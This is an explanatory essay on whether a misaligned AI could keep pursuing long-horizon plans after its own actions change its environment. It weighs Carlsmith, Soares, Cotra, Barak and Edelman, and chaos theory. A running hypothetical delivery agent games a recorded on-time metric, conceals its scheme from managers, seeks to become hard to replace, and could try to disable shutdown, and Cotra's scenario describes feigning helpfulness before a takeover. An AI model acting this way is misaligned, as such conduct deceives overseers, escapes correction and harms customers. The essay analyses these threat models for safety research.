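# Can a misaligned AI system pursue coherent long-horizon plans in environments it has changed?

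## What the question asks

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In many accounts of how such a system could cause a catastrophe, it acts purposefully for months or years, while its own actions and people's responses make the world unlike anything in its training. It is an open question whether a system could keep both its purpose and its competence under those conditions. The evidence comes from the theory of planning and prediction and from experiments on AI agents, which are systems that act through software and other tools as well as answering questions.

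Researchers worry most about loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as situations in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The definition covers both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals, but only the second requires a system that can plan. According to the Consensus, evidence for the relevant capabilities is growing but concerns components, and current systems still cannot cause a full loss of control.

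### A delivery network

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its delivery network. The agent negotiates contracts with carriers, writes the routing software and decides which warehouse holds which goods. The company trained it on several years of the network's records and on simulations built from them. The company wants parcels to reach people's doors on the promised day, but the agent pursues a high recorded on-time rate, which is the share of parcels whose delivery scan is timestamped before the deadline.

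In the training records, deliveries and the recorded rate rose and fell together, so nobody could tell the two goals apart by watching the agent work. Once the agent can change how the network runs, it can raise the recorded rate without improving deliveries, by quoting later delivery dates, dropping addresses that are hard to reach, or paying drivers a bonus for early scans. After a year of new contracts, rewritten software and reorganised stock, the network no longer resembles anything in the training records.

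This agent is misaligned, though authors differ on whether the word describes goals or behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists several usages, in some of which a goal is misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the word to unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. By this definition, the delivery agent's behaviour is misaligned if it drops a village from the map because the village lowers the score, but not if it sends vans into a flood because its forecast was wrong, which is a failure of competence. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to draw this line and doubts that it will always be easy. This matters here because one side of the dispute holds that most failures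 on long tasks will be failures of competence.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The delivery agent has an ordinary fault, in that the target it pursues no longer serves its intended purpose, and the agent need not be hostile to anyone.

### Plans, and what it means to keep to one

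A long-horizon plan has many steps that depend on one another, and its result appears only after work that would take a human weeks or longer. For example, the agent might plan to close two regional warehouses and move their stock to a single large one. It must sign carriers for the longer routes before it moves the stock, and neither step is useful until it changes the software. The on-time rate will probably fall before it rises.

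*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents built on language models, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions between its start and completion. The "time horizon" in reports on AI progress is instead a property of the model, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. The survey distinguishes the horizon from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system retains information between sessions. An agent can have excellent records of the network and still lose track of what it is doing in the warehouse move. A short memory may not stop an agent from finishing the move if the software around the model summarises the work so far without losing anything important.

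The agent needs a world model to choose such a plan. A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict the results of an action. In Carlsmith's account, a system plans by using a model of how actions cause outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes score well against its objectives. He counts a system as planning even if it has no explicit procedure for this, as long as it comes close enough that the description predicts its behaviour.

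With an open-loop plan, the agent would settle every step of the warehouse move in January and carry it out until December without looking at the results. With replanning, it would observe the result of each step and revise the rest of the plan. If a carrier goes bankrupt in April, an open-loop agent keeps assigning parcels to it, while a replanning agent signs another carrier. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI agents, lists repeated replanning among the existing defences against small early errors that grow into severe failures. Replanning requires extra time and computation for monitoring.

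Replanning changes an agent's plan but not necessarily its goal, and much of the dispute depends on this distinction. An agent is coherent if its actions over time serve one goal. If the agent abandons the warehouse move in April, rents forty small depots instead, and buys a rival courier in August, it is still coherent, because all three plans serve the same goal. It would not be coherent if it completed the move exactly as planned long after the move had stopped helping the recorded rate, because its actions would no longer serve its goal.

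Chen and colleagues use the word more broadly, for actions that stay consistent with a single evolving picture of both the goal and the plan, without drift, contradiction or forgotten commitments. That standard is sensible for an engineer who wants a job finished, but it is harder to use as evidence about danger. An agent that drops a commitment because the world has changed can look, from outside, just like an agent that forgot it. Evidence that agents seldom finish their original plans counts against their acting purposefully for a year only if they also abandon the goal.

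### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets now. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning when an agent can only partly observe its environment, formally defines it as any change in the probability distribution of a random variable. This definition covers both a rainy week and a new employment law, so it helps to divide the cases further.

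*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of research on agents that keep learning from reward throughout their lifetime, classifies change by its scope and its driver. The scope is the set of components that vary over time, such as the rewards, the available actions or the transition rule. The transition rule, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When this rule changes, researchers call the environment non-stationary. An agent can also face new situations while the rule stays fixed, by reaching states it has never seen. The driver is the cause of the change, which the review calls passive if it does not depend on the agent's behaviour and active if it does. A shift that an agent causes through its own actions or predictions is called a self-induced distribution shift.

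Crossing the two lines gives four cases, each of which the delivery agent could meet within its year.

| | The agent causes the change | Others cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| **New situations, old rules** | The agent puts most of the stock in one warehouse. Vans, roads and customers behave as before, but the site runs at loads that no training record contains. | A storm shuts the main port for a month. Parcels pile up in places where they never piled up before, though every contract works as it always did. |
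| **New rules** | The agent's bonus for early scans leads drivers to scan parcels before they reach the door. The same instruction to a driver now has a different result. | A city bans deliveries before eight in the morning. A van sent out at five used to finish its round by seven, and now it waits. |

The boundary between the rows depends on how one describes the environment. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a change of variables. If a rule changes with time, p(s′ | s, a, t), a fuller state ŝ = (s, t) can include the time, even though the agent observes only s. The rule over these fuller states, p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a), is fixed, and the apparent change in the rule comes from the part of the state the agent does not observe. In the delivery network, the same change can be described as "scans no longer mean deliveries" or as "drivers still follow their pay, which now favours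 early scans". This is a new rule for an agent that has learned only that scans mean deliveries, but a new situation for one that has learned how people respond to pay.

The redescription has limits when the change is arbitrary. The best action may then depend on an unlimited stretch of history, and according to the review, an arbitrarily changing environment gives a learner no consistent signal to learn from. An agent's ability to plan coherently over long horizons therefore depends largely on how much stable structure underlies the change and how much of that structure the agent has learned.

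The columns also overlap. When a rival cuts its prices in response to the agent's contracts, the rival makes the change but the agent provoked it. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues more generally that the actions of agents, including the learner, help keep the environment changing, and that a single act, such as locking some doors in a labyrinth, can drastically alter the best course of action. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls mixed cases hybrid and considers them the most representative of many real applications, yet the clear majority of the experiments it reviewed used passive change. Adapting to changes scheduled in advance does not show that an agent could cope with changes made in response to its own actions.

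How the agent learns of a change matters too. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt from recent experience without retraining, describes each case by what changes, how it changes over time, and what evidence of the change the agent can observe. The city announces its ban, but nobody tells the agent about the early scans, and the only number it is trying to raise goes up. The survey warns that success with an openly signalled change in rewards and success with a hidden change in the rules are not interchangeable evidence of adaptation. Memory can make a hidden change worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists outdated world models in an agent's stored memory among the main sources of shift, as when an agent relies on notes about the network from March to make decisions in October.

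### Why the argument about power needs sustained planning

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to set out the case for catastrophe premise by premise. He argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build AI systems of a certain kind, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He also argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power in unintended ways, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all these premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

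The systems he has in mind have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, business or military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they use a model of the world to work out which actions would serve their objectives, and then carry those actions out.
- Strategic awareness: the model they plan with is broad and accurate enough to predict, reasonably well, what they could bring about by gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

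The delivery agent plans, and it may outperform any human at logistics. It would gain strategic awareness if its world model also covered, for example, what would happen to the recorded rate if the company replaced the agent, and how exclusive contracts with every carrier would make the agent harder to replace.

Carlsmith says explicitly that none of the three properties requires a long-term or constant goal. The later premises introduce sustained planning. He regards planners with long-term objectives as the most dangerous type, because they have more time to gain and use power, and because a long-term objective can justify short-term sacrifices, such as appearing aligned in order to reach deployment. He adds that an extremely capable system could do great harm in a short time, without a long plan. He also observes that the conditions of deployment will differ from those of training, partly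 because the system's own actions can change the world. Carlsmith counts this as a difficulty for designers, who cannot verify good behaviour in circumstances they have never seen. The system also faces a difficulty, because it has to plan in conditions that are new to it.

Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that leading arguments show AI agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His reason is that agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest to one. This objection concerns what a system would pursue. The argument from power must also show that a system could pursue a goal for a year in a changing world, which is a separate question.

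### What misalignment adds

An aligned agent in the same altered network would face the same prediction problems, but it could work openly. It could ask the operations director which warehouse to close, try the change in one town first, and hear customers' complaints promptly. The misaligned agent can do all this too, as long as doing what the company wants also raises the recorded rate. When the company's wishes conflict with raising that rate, the agent may have to act without help, practice or open feedback. It cannot ask a manager how to make late parcels look on time. A trial run of the scan bonus might expose the scheme, and people who become suspicious may not say so.

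Carlsmith expects strategically aware systems with problematic objectives to have incentives to mislead their testers, and Thorstad grants that a system trying to disempower people would gain little by announcing its plans. Concealment makes an existing problem worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that long tasks often give only sparse and delayed feedback, so an agent has trouble learning which of its actions produced the result.

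The handicap is easy to overstate. If the recorded rate is also the company's official target, managers may reward the agent's choices for months and give it all the help it needs, until someone checks the doorsteps. The agent also practices most of the skills involved, such as negotiating and writing software, every day in legitimate work. Carlsmith values agentic planning partly because it suits complex, novel environments that offer few chances for trial and error.

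There are three competing views. The first is that general capability carries over to a changed world, so a capable system would notice what had changed, revise its plans and continue towards its goal. The second is that limits on prediction make long plans less effective, however capable the planner is. The third is that failures at long horizons would be mostly incoherent, consisting of errors that don't serve any single goal.

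People who hold these views disagree on five points. The first is whether a world model learned from the old network would still predict the new one. The second is whether small errors add up over hundreds of steps or the agent can catch and correct them. The third is how the agent's interventions affect its surroundings. Some expect them to become harder to predict, while others think the agent could make them more orderly. The fourth is opposition, since rivals, regulators and the company itself may change the network on purpose to defeat the agent's plans. The fifth is whether, after a year of such changes, the agent would still be pursuing the recorded on-time rate.

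## The view that a capable system would keep its plans on course

People want AI systems to do work like curing a disease or running a large company. Such work takes many people many years, and nobody can write down the steps beforehand. A system that could do it would have to handle one surprise after another. According to the view that capability carries over to a changed world, the system would handle surprises it caused in the same way, whatever its goal.

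Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a series of brief online notes, gives a short version of the argument, which he and a co-author had worked out at length in 2024. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Work worth years of human labour brings obstacles that nobody can foresee, and each may need a new strategy.
2. A system can get past unforeseen obstacles reliably only if it chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects them to have.
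3. This way of choosing works in any orderly world, so it goes on working after the world has changed, even if the system itself caused the change.
4. The skill serves one goal as well as another, so a misaligned system would have it too.
5. A misaligned system that can do such work could therefore pursue its own goal through changes about as difficult as the obstacles in that work.

The system has to be good enough to do the work its plans require, but it does not have to be superintelligent or choose the best action every time.

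### From unforeseen obstacles to steady pursuit

Gillen argues that a system with useful superhuman abilities must have some model of why actions lead to outcomes, and that the outcome it intends must shape its choice of action. Developers cannot instead train a ready-made response to every possible obstacle, and trying to would waste a great deal of computation. Working out what to do when an obstacle arises uses less. If the delivery agent had only learned to sign the cheapest carrier, it would have no response when every carrier refused its terms. An agent that looks for ways to raise the recorded rate might hire its own drivers.

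Hard work of this kind also requires learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate difficult integrals, because no suitable method existed. An AI system doing comparable work would have to acquire facts and skills missing from its training. If it relied on people to notice each gap, it would work little faster than they do, so Gillen and his co-author expect such systems to direct their own learning. This part of the argument bears most directly on a changed world, because an agent that can learn what its training omitted can also learn how the delivery network behaves after a reorganisation.

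Proponents acknowledge that the argument covers only new obstacles about as difficult as those the system has already overcome. A walking robot may recover from a gentle push and still be unable to get up after a fall. A reorganised delivery network may be no harder to understand than the problems a capable agent solves every day. This is much less clear for a society in the middle of a catastrophe, which nobody could have used as a test.

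Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, ties success at long tasks even more closely to purpose. He observed that the AI systems of the time were poor at tasks such as large, novel engineering projects and did not seem to want anything, and he regarded these as aspects of the same fact. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it achieves that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares says the link between ability and wanting seems almost tautological to him, and under this definition it nearly is. His argument leaves open whether the AI system must keep pursuing the outcome on its own or whether the people supervising it can do part of that work.

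### Why skill might carry over

In an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that an AI system would at some point begin to work very well in areas far outside its training, and that its alignment would not carry over along with its skills. He called this the "sharp left turn". His prediction about skills is the one that supports the third premise. The other concerns how a capable system might come to have the wrong goal.

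Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about adding up and sharing out apples. Training therefore pulls different systems towards similar abilities, which he compares to sliding into a well. A system can develop these abilities fully with any goal, and nothing similar pulls its goal towards the one its developers intended.

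*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute that leans towards Soares's side, says that progress requires generating ideas, selecting those that work, and building on them. A person or group that can do all of this keeps learning without a teacher, and each round creates new options, which causes a self-induced distribution shift. The review argues that skill survives this shift because the same scientific method served both seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology. Seeing whether plans succeed or fail corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals.

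How much correction an agent gets depends on what it is trying to learn. The delivery agent sees the recorded on-time rate every day, so it would soon find out that a new contract had failed. It would have far fewer chances to learn how suspicious its managers were, because the first clear sign might be its removal. For questions like this, the agent needs good judgement before it acts. The review calls this ability discernment and gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month shut in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. AI systems can improve at chess or formal proof with a program that checks each result. No such program exists for military strategy or running a business, and a year-long plan to gain power would need judgement in areas like those.

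In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) describes how training might produce the necessary abilities. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human ratings and other measures of performance. Alex develops an understanding of the world that applies to new problems and learns to make creative plans for distant goals. Magma then deploys many copies to do scientific research, and these transform the world so quickly that people lose track of the details. Magma keeps training Alex on the results of the copies' work, so Alex doesn't have to rely only on what it learned before the world changed.

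Cotra's story shows how training could produce such a planner, but it isn't evidence that it would. She assumes that Alex is generally competent and creative, and says she will not defend the assumption that this kind of training scales far enough. She also assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She does not think this scenario is the most likely one, and expects slower progress and more division of labour between models. Continued training would keep Alex competent only while somebody ran the training. If Alex seized control, it would have to maintain the computers, collect the data and judge the results itself, or make people do so.

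### Choosing what to change, and when

An agent that replans can work without a complete plan for the year, as long as it has a next step that is likely to help and a way to tell whether it did. The agent could still steer the delivery network week by week even if critics who stress the limits of prediction are right that nobody could forecast it twelve months ahead.

The agent also has some control over how much its world changes. It could reorganise one region and watch the results before starting on the next, and keep its old carriers under contract until the new ones proved reliable. It could prefer changes that make its surroundings simpler, such as moving every depot to the same software. A company facing a new law or a storm lacks this control. The agent can also choose when to act. In Cotra's story, Alex keeps looking helpful while it gathers power, and attempts a takeover only when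 it expects to succeed.

This freedom has drawbacks for a misaligned agent. The longer it waits, the more time people have to inspect it, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. Gradual changes also leave a trail that an auditor can follow. Replanning does little to help with an irreversible action, such as an attempt to disable every means of shutting the agent down, because the agent can observe the result but cannot undo it. An agent that paces itself carefully could therefore complete most of a long plan and still depend on a few predictions that it had no chance to test.

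### Assigned work and unassigned work

Suppose the company asks the delivery agent to move all its stock into one warehouse, and the agent finishes in ten months. During those months, managers repair its data feeds, cancel two bad contracts and remind it every week of what they want. Because the agent succeeded partly through the managers' help, its success does not show that it could spend ten months on a scheme they would oppose.

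This is the weakest step in the argument as it applies to existing systems. In his reply to Soares's 2023 essay, Christiano agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in Soares's sense, but says that Soares overstates how closely such wanting is connected to success at long tasks. Other critics in the same discussion describe a setup in which a language model gives good advice on reaching a target despite obstacles, and software carries it out. People choose the target and can replace it at any time. The critics compare the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager does the long-term thinking. Another participant answers that wanting comes in degrees, and that language models running in such software already want things to some extent. That may be so, but a want that lasts only as long as the instruction behind it would not sustain a year of unauthorised work.

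*Context-dependent consequentialism* continues the disagreement as a dialogue between Gillen and a critic. The critic distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts from one that can work towards many goals and takes up different ones in different contexts. A delivery agent of the second kind might pursue the recorded rate when it plans routes and drop that goal when it writes software. It would then fail to carry its scheme from one task to the next, even though it was competent at each of them. Gillen maintains that high capability implies long-term goals that stay stable when the context changes, and that a system that reflected on its context-dependent goals would not keep them. Neither claim follows from success at assigned work, because the instructions can keep the goal stable there.

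*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, distinguishes properties that the argument treats as one. In its example, a rat's behaviour has internal coherence if the rat reaches a lever from any starting position, and behavioural flexibility if it also finds ways around barriers. Tests on assigned tasks mostly measure flexibility, because the tester has already chosen the goal.

Gillen and his co-author reply, reasonably, that human help takes a lot of people's time. They consider a researcher who works twelve hours a day and wants AI to multiply research output by thirty, to 360 hours of work a day. If the AI system works in pieces that would each take a person four hours, the researcher has to check and assign ninety pieces a day, or one every eight minutes. Nobody could properly understand work in a new field at that pace. The system would also have to carry knowledge from one piece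 to the next, so its horizon would no longer be four hours. This suggests that companies will have reasons to try to build systems that work without human help, but an agent's record with frequent human repair is still poor evidence of how it would do without any.

### Whose success was human history?

Soares's main precedent is the human species. Our ancestors evolved without ever building rockets, yet their descendants landed on the moon. People cleared forests, built cities and industrialised, and they kept acting purposefully in surroundings no earlier human had seen. If brains that evolved on the savannah could do this, perhaps a trained AI system could keep pursuing its plans in a world it had changed.

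Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that culture explains the human leap. People pass on part of what they learn, he argues, while other animals' learning is lost when they die. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters the culture, he calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. In his account, the loss of learning at death had been a bottleneck, and removing it suddenly increased what humans could do without any sudden improvement in individual minds. AI developers already put most of their computation into training single large models, so Pope sees no bottleneck of that size left to remove. He allows that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance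 if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves.

Pope also makes a more relevant point, which is that modern people grew up in cities rather than learning to live on the savannah and then having to adapt. Their brains learned from city life from the start. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments. The history of industrialisation is therefore not an example of one agent staying competent, let alone keeping to a plan, after its environment changed.

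*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023) objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz argues that if understanding the mechanism behind a precedent made it useless wherever the mechanism differed, we would have to discard most arguments from precedent. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* concedes that evolution is a loose analogy for AI training, but holds that Pope explains only how people transmit ideas. People also had to recognise which ideas were good and build on them. They went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains and without an outside intelligence giving them better training.

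These replies defend the precedent for humanity as a whole, which is different from a single agent with a single goal. Nobody planned industrialisation. Companies went bankrupt, scientists refuted one another, and new textbooks left out the old mistakes, so people could be wrong for decades without stopping it. The Manhattan Project, a favourite example of people who hold this view, was an institution of thousands of people who checked each other's work. An AI system could imitate an institution by running many copies of itself. The copies would share information and a goal more easily than people do, but they might also share blind spots, which would make them worse at correcting each other.

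A closer human parallel is someone who lives through great change, such as a shopkeeper who starts out delivering by horse-drawn cart and retires delivering by lorry. Many such people kept their purposes and their competence. But they also kept learning, as Pope stresses, and they could hire drivers, ask neighbours and copy rivals. The parallel therefore supports the view for AI systems that keep learning after deployment, but gives it little support for a system whose training has stopped and which can learn only from its notes.

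Pope's side of the debate also makes an argument that supports the opposing view. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it, and they can object to a new plague without being able to make one. Pope and others infer that good preferences trained into an AI system would guide it in situations beyond its current abilities. If they are right, a bad preference could do the same. The delivery agent, for example, would still prefer a higher recorded rate in a network it did not yet understand.

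### Statements and evidence since 2025

Of this view's premises, later gains in capability most support the claim that systems can get past obstacles in long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes at a 50% success rate. In March 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, though it calls its measurements beyond that length unreliable. When Soares wrote in 2023, a critic could reasonably doubt that language models would ever do a day's work unaided, but that doubt is now harder to defend. However, METR's tasks are assigned to the models, mostly involve software, and are much shorter than a long-horizon plan.

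Some evidence also links adaptability to success at longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before robust performance on long tasks, and tests models on simple, automatically generated exercises for each. Scores on an adaptability exercise borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for models to fix. Three other exercises had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the claim that one general skill serves many tasks, but they would also appear if newer models were better at everything. SWE-bench also doesn't test whether models can adapt when the rest of the world responds to what they do.

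The premise about unaided learning has less support. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI systems available in 2025 did not run the full cycle of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas to any significant degree, because they did not permanently retain what they learned while working. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (January 2026), a leading recent statement of the view by the same author, still finds large gaps in language models' ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. It says that power-seeking is likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable agents that learn from reward and care about outcomes, but its author does not think such agents exist yet.

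That makes the view hard to test. Soares admits it is inconvenient that he expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he does not specify the thresholds. A fairer test would give an agent a long task in an environment that its actions alter, without any human repair, and check whether it recovers its competence after each change. Success would support the third premise directly, even if the agent's goal were harmless.

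## The view that long plans run into limits of prediction

Replanning lets the delivery agent recover from a bad forecast, but some of its choices still depend on the distant future. The best site for a new warehouse, for example, depends on fuel prices, where customers live and what rivals do a year or more from now. The second view holds that such things are so hard to predict that even great intelligence would help little. A very capable system might then far outperform people at tasks lasting days or weeks but have only a small advantage in plans lasting years.

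### Barak and Edelman's argument

Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, set out this view in a 2022 essay. They classify goals by when people can judge the result. A short-term goal yields a product that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a scientific paper or the design of a bridge. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries it out. Picking shares to hold for a week is a short-term goal, and raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one. The delivery agent has a short-term goal when it writes routing software and a long-term goal when it decides whether to buy a rival courier.

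Barak and Edelman grant that AI systems will far outperform people in many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build one that plans over years. They dispute how much its superior abilities would help with such plans. The error in any forecast grows with the horizon until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming that next year will be an average year. Beyond that point, a sophisticated forecaster has almost no advantage over a simple one.

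They also object to comparing a powerful AI system with unaided people. By the time such a system exists, people will have AI systems with short-term goals to write software, find security holes and check other systems' work. A misaligned system with long-term goals would have to beat people who already had most of the benefits of AI, and could do so decisively only if long-term planning gave it a large advantage.

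Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both firms write excellent software. The AI chief executive is worth more than the human one only if it finds strategies that a person with AI advice would miss. Barak and Edelman call these strategies "three-dimensional chess", and think unexpected events would upset any plan that depended on a long tree of moves and countermoves. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an executive whose reasons it could not follow.

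The history of chess only partly supports their comparison. In a footnote, they note that teams of people and chess programs beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the much stronger AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Their argument therefore holds only if running a company is less predictable than chess in ways that keep the human useful.

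Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If a system receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. When p is 1 per cent, the system gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time but through 1,000 steps only about four times in 100,000, so on long tasks it rarely receives any signal to learn from. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a company cannot rerun a year. Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will mostly train AI systems on short tasks. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that training on short tasks might still produce a long-term planner, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

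### What leaders' test scores can show

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends less on processing information. Doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, but leaders do not come from that group.

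These data show who becomes a chief executive, which is only indirect evidence of how much ability helps in doing the job. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma. Companies that want several qualities will seldom find somebody exceptional in all of them, so the average ability score will be lower than if they chose on ability alone, even if every extra point helps. Another study of Swedish executives, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, found that those with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was not very large.

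Barak answers that success depends on how well a leader fits the situation. Steve Jobs, for example, succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT. Kosoy finds this unconvincing because one could say the same of mathematicians, who also do brilliant work on one problem and fail at the next. She thinks a large enough gap in talent would still produce lopsided results. The Swedish recruits' scores can't settle the matter because they cover only the human range, and they provide very little evidence about an agent that could read every contract in the delivery industry overnight.

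### What chaos rules out

The mathematics of chaos gives the view a more precise basis. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ₀, then after time t the error has grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

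T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon very slowly. Suppose the error doubles every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Each thousandfold improvement in precision divides δ₀ by 1,000, which extends the horizon by (1/λ) ln 1,000, or about 20 days. This is because a thousand is roughly ten doublings, at two days each. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerated error.

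No amount of intelligence can remove the initial error altogether. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, list sources of error including the finite precision of instruments, outside disturbances and, at the smallest scales, quantum uncertainty. They put the limit for detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which local historical averages give better forecasts. In a companion essay on pinball, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disk. By the same formula, aiming a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by about four bounces.

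A chaotic system can still have predictable averages. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next March may know how often it rains in March. Such averages are stable in simple chaotic systems, but Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which they are not. In non-stationary chaos, the averages change unpredictably, and in multistable chaos, the long-run pattern depends on how the system started. If an agent has rebuilt the delivery network, last year's averages may no longer apply. The rule of thumb that Barak and Edelman fall back on would then be less reliable, both for the agent and for anyone trying to stop it.

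It is uncertain how far this applies to companies and societies. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that most systems people care about are messier than their examples, which makes the unpredictability of those systems harder to prove. AI Impacts thinks that markets probably contain some chaos, because so many people in them react to one another. For a courier business, then, the formula is an analogy, and λ has no known value.

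AI Impacts also corrects Barak and Edelman's suggestion that doing as well as possible takes less skill at long horizons because simple rules are then the best available. Finding good rules for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be very hard. Extra intelligence instead brings less benefit at long horizons, because even the best forecast is not much better than an ordinary one. Intelligence would make the greatest difference at medium horizons, where good forecasts exist but are hard to find. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligent system may be smaller than many expect, but that the argument does not show it to be close to zero.

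### Growth that does not settle down

Kosoy's main objection is that the theory applies to a kind of system that does not include wealth and technology. In many chaotic systems confined to a limited range of states, information about the starting state eventually stops helping with prediction, leaving only a fixed probability distribution. The weather is roughly like this, but Kosoy points out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time and are still far from their physical limits. A planner that cannot predict the details of the next decade may therefore still know how to finish it with more resources than its rivals.

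Barak replied that the future consists of a trend, which may keep rising but which a simple model captures about as well as a complicated one, and a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. He cited theorems about functions with yes-or-no inputs to argue that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so simple rules should work better at long horizons. Kosoy doubted that those theorems apply. She argued that many processes run at once on different timescales, and that the state a fast process settles into acts as a control on the slower ones. A planner could therefore start from the slowest process and work back to what it should do today.

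The delivery agent example supports part of each position. The agent cannot predict which vans will break down next March, and anyone can predict that parcel volumes will probably keep rising, so its intelligence gives it little advantage in either forecast. But if it invents a better sorting machine, it changes its own growth trend. Barak's reply is about how accurately a planner can predict growth, and it gives much less reason to think that a more capable planner could not grow faster than others.

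### Steering without a long forecast

A system that acts can also manage with less foresight than one that only predicts. AI Impacts gives the example of the weather, which people cannot forecast more than ten days ahead but can partly control by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust their actions every day. A commenter on Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues more generally that the more control an agent has, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

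The predictability formula shows why. If an agent measures the system again after every interval τ and corrects the error, the error stays within about δ₀ e^(λτ). In the example where error doubles every two days, an agent that checks daily lets the error grow to only about 1.4 times its measurement error. It needs a model that is accurate for one day and an action strong enough to cancel one day's growth. Forecasting the whole year in advance, by contrast, required a measurement error 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest error the agent could tolerate.

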